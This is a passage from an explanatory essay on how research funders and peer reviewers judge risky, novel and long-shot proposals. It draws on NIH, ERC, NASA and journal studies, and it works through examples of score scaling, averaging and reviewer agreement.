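Risk is hard to observe, so they used four measures calculated from the papers that a grant had produced. The table compares renewal rates for the riskiest and safest tenths of grants on each measure. For disruption, the tenths are of all PubMed papers instead.

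| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal gap, in percentage points | Gap after adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide spread between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the earlier research it drew on | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Keyword pairs new to the researcher in the past five years | 6.9 | 9.2 |
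| Standing out | Keyword pairs that no other grant from the same institute, panel and year mentions | 4.0 | 3.0 |

On every measure, NIH renewed the riskier grants less often. The last column adds up the separate estimates for the two ends and adjusts for how many papers a researcher published and where. It is hard to say which column is closer to the truth. A productive researcher may deserve renewal for reasons unrelated to risk, which favours the adjustment. But a risky project may lose its renewal because it yielded fewer good papers, and then the adjustment removes part of the penalty for risk from the estimate. Azoulay and Greenblatt report both sets of results for this reason.

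Novelty was measured as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in PubMed within the previous three years. More novel grants were renewed more often, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. Controlling for novelty barely changed the penalties for risk. Novelty was only weakly correlated with the measures of risk: 0.32 with pivoting, 0.16 with standing out, and almost zero with extreme outcomes and disruption.

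The conclusion depends partly on which measures are called novelty. Pivoting counts combinations that are new to the researcher, and standing out counts combinations that are unusual in the panel's portfolio, so a sceptic could call both kinds of novelty. On that reading, the panels liked ideas that were new to science and disliked ideas that were new to the applicant or unusual for the panel. The novelty measure also gives credit for combinations that somebody else introduced a year or two earlier, so it may partly measure whether a laboratory keeps up with active topics. Azoulay and Greenblatt obtained similar results when they counted only pairs from the past year.

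Azoulay and Greenblatt had data only on grants that NIH funded, not on proposals that its panels turned down. They couldn't separate researchers who failed to win renewal from those who never applied, although they think most did apply. Their sample also left out projects that failed so badly they produced no papers. Nothing was randomly assigned, so a hidden difference between cautious and adventurous researchers could explain part of the gap. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as associations, not effects, and suspect that the true penalty for risk is larger, because the riskiest proposals were probably rejected at the first application.

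They also asked whether the penalty was too harsh. If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants that win renewal should turn out better than the others. Patents cited papers from riskier renewed grants more often, which fits that prediction, but for extreme outcomes the pattern reversed after adjusting for how productive the first cycle had been. The comparison also covers all renewed grants, while a change in policy would affect those near the cutoff, and the risky grants it added might do no better than the grants they replaced.

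### Other funders

The European Research Council (ERC) began in 2007 with a mission to support "high risk/high gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, examined the ERC's first seven years, when it funded about 4,400 of some 43,000 applications. They scored each applicant's earlier papers for novelty, using Wang and colleagues' measure of new combinations of cited journals. Applicants with highly novel papers were less likely to win, and the penalty was larger for people early in their careers. Even those with a paper among the 1% most cited in its field did worse than equally cited applicants with a more conventional record.

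The funding did little to encourage novelty. Established researchers who won grants didn't publish significantly more novel work than those who lost. Early-career winners did publish more novel work than applicants rejected in the second round, but partly because those applicants had cut back on it. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that the system doesn't reward risk.

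Veugelers and colleagues used novelty as a proxy for risk in their working paper. For the 2025 journal version, they replaced "risky" with "novel" in the title, which describes more accurately what they measured. They didn't score the proposals, and an applicant with a record of novel work can propose a safe project.

Veugelers and colleagues review results from other countries, which point in a similar direction but not uniformly. In a Swiss programme for collaborative and breakthrough research, scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply and less likely to win. In French programmes for new areas of research, such scientists also applied more often, but their chances of winning were no better than anyone else's. In Japan, competitive grants were more likely to back novel work by senior researchers and men than by junior researchers and women, which suggests that reviewers'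 tolerance for novelty depends on who proposes it.

### Finished papers

The pattern reverses at journals, which judge research after it is done. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, measuring novelty by unusual combinations of journals in each manuscript's reference list. According to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022), the sample included 20,538 manuscripts sent to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even among those that reviewers rated equally.

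Editors seem to account for much of this. *Does peer review stifle innovation?* (Teplitskiy and Peng, 2020), an earlier analysis of two biology journals, found that reviewers had no preference for or against novel work, while the leading journal's editors selected for it at every stage. In an early version of the paper, also called *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, the leading journal's acceptance rate was 18.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of submissions than for the least novel fifth. The middle-ranking journal showed no consistent preference.

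Wadley, who wrote the university's account of the study, says that journals favour novel research that is well situated in the existing literature. More novel papers may also spend longer with journals, as they did in Liang, Mao and Li's research on some 700,000 publications, described in Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022).

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, analysed 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications* along with their reviews. Reviewers disagreed more about the novelty of moderately innovative papers when the authors used more promotional language. Such language made almost no difference to disagreement about papers of very high or very low novelty. The sample contains only accepted papers, so it can't show whether promotional language helps a paper get accepted.

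### Untested ideas and proven ones

Much of the conflict between these studies disappears if reviewers mark novel ideas down before anyone has tried them and favor them afterwards. Boudreau's evaluators read short proposals for work that nobody had done. Journal editors read finished manuscripts, and NIH renewal panels judged researchers who had already published from the grant. By that stage many of the new ideas that didn't work had dropped out, and reviewers no longer had to guess whether the rest would work.

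A bias against novelty at the first application could even cause novel projects to be renewed more often. Suppose a panel funds familiar proposals that rate 6 out of 10 on everything apart from novelty, but requires an 8 from novel ones. The novel projects it funds will be stronger on average, so a renewal panel that ignored novelty would renew a larger share of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding that NIH renews novel work more often is therefore compatible with such a bias, though it doesn't demonstrate one.

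The ERC results are harder to explain. ERC panels could see that the applicants' novel work had succeeded well enough to be published, but still preferred other applicants. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were less likely to appear in prestigious journals or to attract many citations in their first years, so panels that relied on those signs may have underrated the people who wrote them. But NIH renewal panels might have faced the same problem, and they favoured novelty. The studies also measured novelty with different formulas, one using keywords and the other cited journals, and neither team applied both to the same applications. The results could differ because of the funders, the formulas, or whether the panels were judging a person or a grant.

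The studies also don't settle whether reviewers are wrong to mark down untested new ideas, because none of them followed the novel proposals that panels rejected. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators didn't disagree more about novel proposals than about familiar ones, even though novel work should produce a wider range of outcomes. If reviewers can't see that wider range, a funder can't tell from their scores which new ideas might have the best results.

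## Feasibility, and how much weight it gets

In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, doubts about whether anyone could carry out a new idea explained only about a quarter of the novelty penalty. Doubts about feasibility also count against ideas that aren't new. A reviewer who gives a low feasibility score may think that the idea won't work, that the team will fail to do the work, that the budget or deadline is too small, or that nobody yet knows how to begin. A scoring form records the same low number in each case, although a funder should respond to each doubt differently.

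### What a low score can mean

Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, use IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the ice at the South Pole, to separate these doubts. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, but when one hits an atom in the ice, the collision can produce a faint blue light. Readings from nearby sensors can then show which direction the neutrino came from. The physicist Francis Halzen and a co-author proposed the idea in 1987, before any instrument had been built in deep ice.

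Natural uncertainty is doubt about whether the thing researchers are looking for is there to find. Even a perfect telescope would have detected nothing if distant cosmic events rarely sent neutrinos through the Antarctic. Physicists could estimate how likely this was from earlier experiments.

Methodological uncertainty is doubt about whether the method will work. It can be epistemic, meaning that the science behind the method may be wrong. For example, part of IceCube's strategy relied on recent theory about how black holes form. It can be technical, meaning that nobody has worked out the details. The IceCube team didn't know how deep it had to drill to reach ice without bubbles, which scatter light. It can also be organisational, as with getting a drilling crew and its equipment to the South Pole and keeping them working there.

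Sometimes a reviewer can't estimate the chance of success at all, a situation that Franzoni and Stephan call ambiguity or radical uncertainty. Suppose a reviewer gives two proposals a 20% chance each. The first estimate is based on other researchers' results with the same method, while the second is a guess because nobody has tried anything like it. Experiments on decision-making suggest that most people would prefer the first proposal. Yet a small, inexpensive test might show that the second is easy.

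| The reviewer's doubt | At IceCube | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature may say no | Too few detectable neutrinos might reach the ice | Earlier measurements, or doing the search |
| The method or team may fail | The ice might be too cloudy, or the drilling too slow | A pilot, a backup plan or a stronger team |
| The money or time is too small | A first grant of $50,000 could never have paid for a telescope | A larger grant, or a smaller first step |
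| Nobody can estimate the odds | No one had built such an instrument | A cheap exploratory study |

A feasibility score usually concerns the main aim, but a project that misses that aim can still find something. Halzen's team put early sensors in ice that turned out to be full of bubbles. While looking for a way to rescue the work, the team realised it had built the world's most sensitive detector of supernovae, or exploding stars. Franzoni and Stephan think reviewers should also estimate the chance and value of such secondary results, at least for projects that explore something unknown or build a new instrument.

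### Two years or ten

A feasibility score means little until someone states the budget, the deadline and the tools. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the 3 billion base pairs, or chemical "letters", of human DNA within 15 years. Franzoni and Stephan note that existing techniques were good enough to guarantee eventual success, so the doubt was about how long it would take.

The plan required sequencing an average of 200 million base pairs a year. At that pace, two years would have covered 400 million, or 13% of the genome, and ten years would have covered two-thirds. A panel would therefore have been right to call the whole job infeasible in two years. But the project produced a working draft within ten years, largely because the technology improved. Although a draft is less than a finished sequence, a reviewer in 1990 who judged a ten-year plan by the tools of 1990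 would still have been too pessimistic.

Extra time helps with some doubts and not others. Franzoni and Stephan calculate the chance of a finding as

P = p × q

where q is the chance that the thing is there to find and p is the chance that the method works if it is. Suppose that building a new instrument takes a year per attempt and that each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working. Then p is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over two years and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% over ten. If q is 50%, the chance of a finding is 18% over two years and 45% over ten, and no amount of time or money can raise it above 50%. Real attempts aren't independent, since researchers learn from each failure, sometimes that they should give up.

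A longer deadline can make an idea more feasible without making it a better bet, because ten years of work costs more than two. Still, if the form doesn't state a deadline, one reviewer may picture a two-year grant and another a ten-year programme, and their scores will differ even if they agree about the science. Tractability ratings partly avoid this problem because they specify the amount of extra effort.

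### Evidence before the grant

Applicants can answer doubts about a method by doing some of the work before they apply. NIH panels scored the strength of these preliminary results until 2006. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, report a widespread concern that the results still influence the overall score. When NIH was funding a large effort to determine protein structures, researchers used the phrase "no crystal, no grant" because applicants had very little chance of a grant unless they already had a crystal of the protein to analyse.

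A panel has good reason to want the crystal, because it removes a large technical doubt, but somebody had to take that risk before the panel met. Researchers commonly pay for the early experiments out of a previous grant, which Franzoni and Stephan call a "back burner" approach. Newcomers without a grant can't do this. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH's penalty for risky work at renewal was larger for new investigators, though their study doesn't show whether a lack of money for early experiments was the reason.

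NIH has a few programmes that neither expect nor require preliminary data. One of them, the Director's Pioneer Award, pays $700,000 a year for five years, but NIH makes only about seven awards a year and roughly 5% of applicants succeed. By Stephan and Franzoni's figures, the award accounts for less than 0.2% of the money that NIH gives to outside researchers. Another, the R21, provides up to $275,000 over two years for the early stages of a project. Stephan and Franzoni doubt that it encourages much risk, because its holders often need quick publications to support their next R01 application.

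*More on Criterion Scores* (2010), an analysis by NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences, gives some idea of how much doubts about method count in an ordinary review. It covers 360 R01 applications from a single funding round. Of the five criteria, approach correlated most closely with the final overall score (0.74), so approach scores alone could account for about 55% of the variation in overall scores. Approach also covers the rigour of the design, so the correlation is only a rough guide to the weight of feasibility. A reviewer who disliked an application for some other reason may also have marked down its approach.

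### A contest for bold ideas at a drug company

Reviewers don't always favour potential over feasibility, even when their organisation tells them to. *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) studies an internal contest at one of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies. The organisers wanted breakthroughs and thought the company's scientists were too quick to dismiss risky ideas. Each winning team would get about $2 million and 18 months to work on its project. Reviewers cut 165 applications to 12, and those 12 teams presented by video in August 2020, in three sessions of four.

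Employees who watched could score each project from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The weights were three for transformational potential, two each for feasibility and team, and one each for breadth of use and time to a first prototype. The sessions had 141 participants, counting some people more than once, and produced 503 evaluations. At the end of each session, participants could divide an imaginary $100 among its four projects while looking at their own weighted scores, but only 61 did so.

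Krieger and Nanda compared how each evaluator divided the money with the division their scores implied. Someone who scored all four projects equally, for example, should have given each $25. But evaluators gave less to projects with uneven scores than to projects with the same overall score and no obvious weakness. The uneven projects tended to have high potential but low feasibility or a long wait for a prototype. An evaluator who gave a project 5 for potential and 1 for timescale gave it about $9.50 less than its overall score implied, a cut equal to 38% of the average project's $25.

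Whether the evaluators were wrong depends on what a point means. Under the contest's formula, a project with 5 for potential and 1 for feasibility earns 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17 points from those two qualities. A project with 3 and 4 also earns 17. But expected value comes from multiplying payoff by probability, not from adding them. If points are proportional to payoff and probability, the products are 5 and 12, and the evaluators were right to prefer the balanced project. Adding works only if each point multiplies the payoff or the probability by a fixed amount, because

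ln(pv) = ln p + ln v

In that case, if the weights are right, the two projects are equally good and the evaluators had no reason to mark down the uneven one. The form defined only the ends of the scale, with 1 as poor and 5 as excellent. Since a few projects produce most of the value in research, the step from 4 to 5 for potential may represent a very large increase in value. If it does, marking down the uneven project would be a serious mistake.

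Krieger and Nanda have no data on how the projects turned out, so they can't settle the matter. Their evaluators also had only 12 projects to consider and were spending imaginary money. The committee that awarded the real money seems to have been a little bolder. Three of its four winners were among the audience's top four, but the other ranked ninth in the audience's overall scores and third for transformational potential.

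### Specialists and outsiders at NASA

*When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation* (Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues, 2023) examines whether expertise changes the weight people give to feasibility. The researchers used designs for a robotic arm for Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the space station and does routine chores. NASA had collected the designs through public contests. In 2021 the researchers recruited evaluators through Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for contract work. Of the 18,765 people who registered, 374 completed the task, for $25 each.

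Every evaluator received ten designs, chosen at random from two contests, and rated each from 1 to 7 for novelty, feasibility and overall quality. The study covered 101 designs and 3,850 evaluator-design pairs. The researchers counted people as robotics experts if they scored at least 13 out of 17 on a skills test and had two years' work experience in the field. They counted anyone with work experience in aerospace or defence as an aerospace expert.

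Experts in either field rated feasibility about 0.4 points lower than other people. Lane and colleagues then estimated how closely overall quality ratings followed the novelty and feasibility ratings. In the table, a weight of 0.55 means that, among designs with the same novelty rating, each extra point for feasibility went with an extra 0.55 points for quality.

| Evaluators | Weight on feasibility | Weight on novelty | Feasibility relative to novelty |
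|---|---|---|---|
| Without robotics expertise | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.5 times |
| With robotics expertise | 0.71 | 0.29 | 2.5 times |
| Without aerospace expertise | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.5 times |
| With aerospace expertise | 0.71 | 0.26 | 2.7 times |

Everyone gave feasibility more weight than novelty, but the gap was much larger among experts. *Are Experts Blinded by Feasibility*, an earlier version of the study, says experts put feasibility first, at the expense of more novel designs. Lane and colleagues suggest that specialists focus on the components they know and find more ways those components could fail.

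In the 2023 version, Lane and colleagues emphasise that people with expertise in both fields showed less of this preference. These people commented more on how the whole device would work, and Lane and colleagues conclude that they are better at appreciating a new design that could also be built. The difference may be small. Each kind of expertise adds about 0.16 to the weight on feasibility, and the estimate for people with both subtracts 0.19 from the total. If the separate effects stay about the same size in that calculation, someone with both kinds gives feasibility 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.19 = 0.13 more weight than an outsider does, which is only slightly less than the 0.16 for a specialist in one field. The group with both kinds of expertise was also small, because only 13% of the evaluators had any aerospace experience.

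The organisers told evaluators beforehand that NASA's own experts had judged the designs on feasibility and mass, which may have encouraged everyone to give feasibility more weight. Nobody knew the designs' true quality, so the study can't show whether outsiders or specialists ranked them better. A robotic arm has to work in orbit, where failure is expensive, and reviewers of early research have less reason to be as strict about feasibility. Expertise doesn't always make people cautious. In an experiment with biomedical researchers, Carson and colleagues found that those with the most expertise in a field were more willing to back proposals that reviewers disagreed about, though less so as budgets tightened.

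### How much caution is reasonable

Public funders have good reasons to care about feasibility. Funding a project that can't work leaves less money for those that can. Applicants also have an incentive to be optimistic, and some know less than they think. Halzen's team originally told its funder, the US National Science Foundation, that clear ice lay about 500 metres down, which was wrong by about 1,000 metres. Halzen later said that "it's pretty clear we had no idea what we were doing". A reviewer who predicted that the plan would fail as written would have been right.

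Sceptics can also have solid evidence and still be wrong. In the early 2000s many doctors doubted that drugs could turn the immune system against cancer, because cancer vaccines had shown little benefit and several antibodies that stimulate immune cells had caused serious side effects. James Allison was working on an antibody that blocks a molecule which holds immune cells back. Large drug companies weren't interested, so he developed it with a small biotechnology company. Ipilimumab won US approval in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Doctors had judged the whole family of treatments by its failures, which is often sensible, but ipilimumab worked differently from the treatments that had failed.

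*Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) describes similar trouble for the pioneers of mRNA drugs. These cases show that doubts about feasibility can block valuable work, but not how often they do.

Sometimes a funder can let people try. When NASA announced its Space Robotics Challenge, its specialists believed that nobody could complete the tasks, according to Route Fifty (2017). Kevin Knoedler, competing alone, completed all 18. The specialists' mistake did little harm because NASA ran the contest anyway, whereas a grant panel with the same doubts would probably have turned Knoedler down.

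A more general problem is that review can count the same doubt several times. Franzoni and Stephan point out that three of the five criteria on NIH's old form (approach, investigators and environment) partly reflect the chance of success. Reviewers then considered that chance again when judging overall impact. The drug company's formula scored feasibility and timescale separately, and evaluators tended to give the two similar ratings.

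Counting the chance of success twice can severely penalize long shots. Idea B, with its 5% chance of a payoff of 200, was a better bet than idea A, with its 60% chance of 10. But a reviewer who double-counts will value A at 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6 and B at 0.05 × 0.05 × 200 = 0.5, and will prefer A.

To prevent this, Franzoni and Stephan propose that reviewers give no overall score. Each reviewer would estimate the value of the main result on a scale from 0 to 100 and the probability of getting it, then do the same for any secondary result. A formula would combine the estimates so the chance of success would count exactly once. Stephan and Franzoni said in 2023 that no funder had yet used the method.

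The formula they print needs a correction. For results worth u₁ and u₂ with probabilities P₁ and P₂, it is

Y = u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ + (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂

The first two terms already include the cases where both results occur, so the last term counts them again. With a 10% chance of a main result worth 80 and a 50% chance of a secondary result worth 20, the expected value is 8 + 10 = 18, but the printed formula gives 23. The error grows as both results become more likely, so it would tend to favour safe projects. Dropping the last term corrects this.

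The method also needs reviewers who can make a meaningful estimate, and Franzoni and Stephan accept that for some early ideas nobody can. Reviewers can still judge a small first step. In 1988 the National Science Foundation used a scheme that didn't require outside review to give Halzen's team $50,000 to study how clear the polar ice was. The useful question then was whether $50,000 could reveal something about the ice. Nobody could sensibly have judged a plan to fill a cubic kilometre of it with sensors, so a panel that demanded one would have had to reject the idea. The foundation began paying for that full-scale detector, IceCube, in 2000, after a smaller array had tested the detection method, and the team finished building it in 2010.

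## Turning many scores into one ranking

Even when reviewers correctly judge an idea's payoff and chance of success, a long shot can rank too low because the funder loses information when it combines their scores. The funder usually asks for each judgment on a short scale, adds or multiplies the scores across criteria, and averages across reviewers. It often also lets reviewers see each other's scores. Each of these steps can lower a long shot's rank.

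### What a short scale does to a large payoff

In the earlier example, idea A has a 60% chance of a payoff of 10, and idea B has a 5% chance of a payoff of 200. Suppose a rater scores both from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, and the organisers multiply the two scores. The rater might reasonably give A a 4 on each, and B a 5 for importance and a 2 for tractability. A then gets 16 and B gets 10, although B has the higher expected value. Adding the scores also puts A first, by 8 to 7.

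| | A | B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 10 | 200 | 20 times higher |
| Importance score | 4 | 5 | 1.25 times higher |
| Chance of success | 60% | 5% | 12 times lower |
| Tractability score | 4 | 2 | 2 times lower |
| Expected value | 6 | 10 | 1.7 times higher |
| Product of the scores | 16 | 10 | 1.6 times lower |

The rater judged both ideas correctly. The scale shrinks both differences between them, but it shrinks the difference in payoff much more, and payoff is the only argument for B.

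The importance scale also stops at 5, so B would still score 5 if its payoff were 2,000. When organisers multiply scores, an idea with a 2 for tractability can never score above 10, so an idea with a 3 and a 4 will always beat it, however much the first idea might be worth. Because a few projects produce much of the value in research, the cap hides the largest differences between ideas.

Organisers can fix this by making each point represent a fixed multiple and then adding the scores. Suppose an importance score of 1 means a payoff of 3 and each further point triples it, so that 5 means 243. A tractability score of 5 means near certainty, and each point below that divides the chance by three. With decimals, A gets 2.1 + 4.5 = 6.6 and B gets 4.8 + 2.3 = 7.1, which ranks them correctly. If the form accepts only whole numbers, rounding gives both ideas 7, even though B's expected value is two-thirds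 higher.

In practice, reviewers' scores cluster in part of the scale. Among 100,104 new NIH applications in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, scores for significance averaged 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of applications fell between 2.0 and 4.4. Scores for approach varied a little more, with a standard deviation of 1.4. NIH doesn't add the two scores, but if an organiser did, approach would affect the ranking more than significance, even with equal weights.

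### One enthusiast among several sceptics

A long shot can still rank high when scores are averaged. Suppose four experts put B's chance of success at 1% and a fifth, who knows of a promising method, puts it at 21%. The average is 5%, so B is worth 10 and still beats A. A funder that can't tell which expert is right has good reason to weight their estimates equally.

A 1-to-5 form shrinks the differences between the same opinions. The four sceptics give B a 1 for tractability and the enthusiast gives it a 3, for an average of 1.4. Multiplied by 5 for importance, that gives B a score of 7, against 16 for A. B also scores poorly if coordinators take the median of the experts' probabilities, as they usually do in Delphi exercises. The median is 1%, which makes B worth only 2.

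The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose one reviewer gives an idea 5 for importance and 5 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 1. Multiplying each reviewer's scores gives 25 and 1, which average 13. Averaging each criterion before multiplying gives 3 × 3 = 9. The difference is the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores rise and fall together across reviewers:

average of products = product of averages + covariance

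An organiser who publishes only the average for each criterion therefore hides the fact that one person thought the idea both important and workable.

A critic can also move a strong project's average more than an enthusiast can. If all five reviewers give a project an 8 on a scale where 9 is best, changing one score to a 9 raises the average by 0.2, while changing one to a 1 lowers it by 1.4. Jerrim and de Vries, cited by Carson and colleagues, found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviewers had rated it highly.

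### How much reviewers agree

How scores are combined would matter less if reviewers mostly gave the same proposal the same score. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications and found no agreement in the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score, although all had the same instructions. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, but one reviewer's 2 could be another's 4.

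Researchers usually express agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. With a reliability of 1, reviewers always give the same proposal the same score. With a reliability of 0, a score carries no information about which proposal the reviewer read. For the average of n reviewers,

reliability = V / (V + E/n)

where V is the variance between proposals and E is the variance among reviewers of the same proposal. Pier and colleagues' estimate was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

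Critics object that their sample made a low figure almost inevitable. NIH had funded all 25 applications, so they differed little in quality, and reliability falls towards zero as V shrinks, even if reviewers are just as careful. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, tested this on 2,076 applications from the full range NIH receives and on 72 from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs reviews for funders. Three reviewers agreed fairly well across the full range. When they kept only the top-scoring two-thirds or so of applications, the reliability estimate dropped to zero.

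Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a sample between those extremes. They had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, half funded at the first attempt and half only after revision. About 26 scientists read each proposal, many more than in most studies.

| Study | Proposals | Reliability of three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25, all funded | 0 |
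| Forscher and colleagues | 48, half funded at the first attempt | 0.2 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 at NIH, whole range | 0.61 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 72 at the biological sciences institute, whole range | 0.64 |

Reviewers seem able to separate weak proposals from strong ones, but have great trouble ranking the strong ones. Some of the drop in reliability that Erosheva and colleagues found comes from their method. They sorted proposals by the same scores whose reliability they then measured, and proposals with similar average scores will look alike whatever their true quality. Even so, a funder with money for one proposal in eight has to choose among the strong proposals.

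Similarly, pairs of reviewers in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* agreed about whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap arises because two reviewers who call most applications unfundable will often agree by accident.

The largest study covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. Reviewers' expertise and similarity in age and gender mostly made little difference to how much they agreed, and reviewers picked for their expertise disagreed slightly more, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Habitually harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Another 24.1% depended on the application,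 and 55.2% was unexplained. Correcting each reviewer's scores for personal strictness would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

High agreement doesn't always help a funder either. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of an EU programme that supports researchers' careers, reports very high agreement among the programme's reviewers and suggests that the strength of the proposals may partly explain it. If every proposal deserves about 90 out of 100, reviewers will give nearly identical scores and still be unable to say which is best.

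### Which errors averaging removes

A funder can raise reliability by adding reviewers. Forscher and colleagues estimated that NIH would need 12 reviewers per proposal, rather than three, to reach a reliability of 0.5 for overall impact, and between 17 and 21 to reach it for significance. A long shot has to win on significance, where a small panel's average score is less reliable than it is for overall impact.

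Adding reviewers works because independent errors tend to cancel. Errors that reviewers share don't. If S is the variance of the shared error and I the variance of each reviewer's independent error, then

error variance of the average = S + I/n

With S = 1 and I = 3, the error variance is 2 with three reviewers and 1.25 with twelve, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 1.

The penalty for novelty may be one error that reviewers share. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, about 14 evaluators scored each proposal, and the penalty remained after their scores were averaged. Measuring reliability can't reveal such an error, because reviewers who make the same mistake about a proposal agree with one another. Forscher and colleagues' reviewers agreed more on the investigator than on any other NIH criterion, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues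 suspect that reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently but may be a poor measure of the project.

If reviewers share a bias, a larger panel can make things worse for the ideas they underrate. Suppose a funder's cutoff is 7.0 and a long shot would average 6.5 if every possible reviewer scored it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the long shot's average will land above the cutoff by chance about 28% of the time with three reviewers and 12% of the time with twelve. The larger panel is better if 6.5 is a fair score. But if the idea deserves a 7.5 and reviewers as a group are too harsh on it, the larger panel is more likely to reject it by mistake.

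### What happens when reviewers see each other's scores

Discussion may not correct what averaging can't, though funders often hope it will, because each panel can settle on a different view. In the mock NIH panels described in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 among members of the same panel, but agreement between different panels on the same applications was −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

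Discussion may change fewer decisions than these figures suggest. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line and usually brings the assigned reviewers' scores closer together. For long shots, which way scores move matters as much as how often they move.

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two real competitions at a US medical school. In 2017 the school asked for short proposals to solve health problems with computing, and gave twelve awards of up to $1,000. In 2018 it asked for research on the microbes in the human body, and gave five awards of up to $50,000. Across the two competitions, 369 evaluators reviewed 97 projects, making 761 evaluator-project pairs. The evaluators did not know who the applicants or the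 other evaluators were.

Each evaluator first scored a proposal alone. Nearly all of them then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, labeled as other reviewers' scores, and could revise their own. The researchers had made up those scores, so any pattern in the revisions came from the scores themselves and not from something other reviewers had noticed. In the 2017 competition, the invented scores were always somewhat above or below the evaluator's own. In 2018, the researchers randomly picked a low, middle or high range.

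Compared with evaluators who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. The gap between these figures probably overstates how much more influence lower scores had, because the two groups already differed. Evaluators who had given very high scores mostly saw lower ones, and those who had given very low scores mostly saw higher ones. Among evaluators who began in the middle of the scale, and so could have seen either, the figures were 0.63 down and 0.56 up. The gap in this group ranged from 0.05 to 0.40 points, depending on the adjustments. Lower scores had more influence in every version of the analysis, but it's hard to say how much more.

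The evaluators' explanations in the 2018 competition suggest why. Evaluators who saw lower scores discussed the evaluation criteria, such as the proposal's impact or methods, in 85% of their comments, compared with 74% for those who saw higher scores and 62% for those who saw similar ones. People who learned that others were harsher seem to have gone back to look for faults. One evaluator who had given a 5 saw that other scores ranged from 1 to 3, lowered the score to 3, and wrote that the clinical impact would be minimal. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found a related imbalance in an experiment with mock reviews, where a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

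To see what sharing real scores might do, Lane and colleagues looked at the 160 cases where the invented range happened to contain the average of the other reviewers' actual scores. In these, 40 evaluators lowered their scores, 14 raised them and 106 kept them the same. Reviewers' scores for the same project moved closer together. Four of the ten projects that would have won the first competition lost their places, as did two of the five in the second. This subset had only about two reviewers per project, so small revisions could reorder the list, and turnover in a full panel would probably be lower.

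Sharing scores favoured projects with few weaknesses, and Lane and colleagues infer that it therefore favours conservative ones. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how risky the projects were. Their evaluators also saw only numbers, whereas in a real panel an enthusiast can explain what the critics have missed.

The effect of this asymmetry depends on how much reviewers disagree at first. Suppose five reviewers all give a steady project a 7, on a scale where 9 is best, and give a divisive project 9, 9, 9, 4 and 3. The steady project averages 7.0 and the divisive one 6.8. If the reviewers then see each other's scores, and the three enthusiasts each lower theirs by 0.76 while the two critics each raise theirs by 0.45, the divisive project falls to about 6.5. The steady project stays at 7.0 because its reviewers already agree.

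### Counting disagreement in a project's favour

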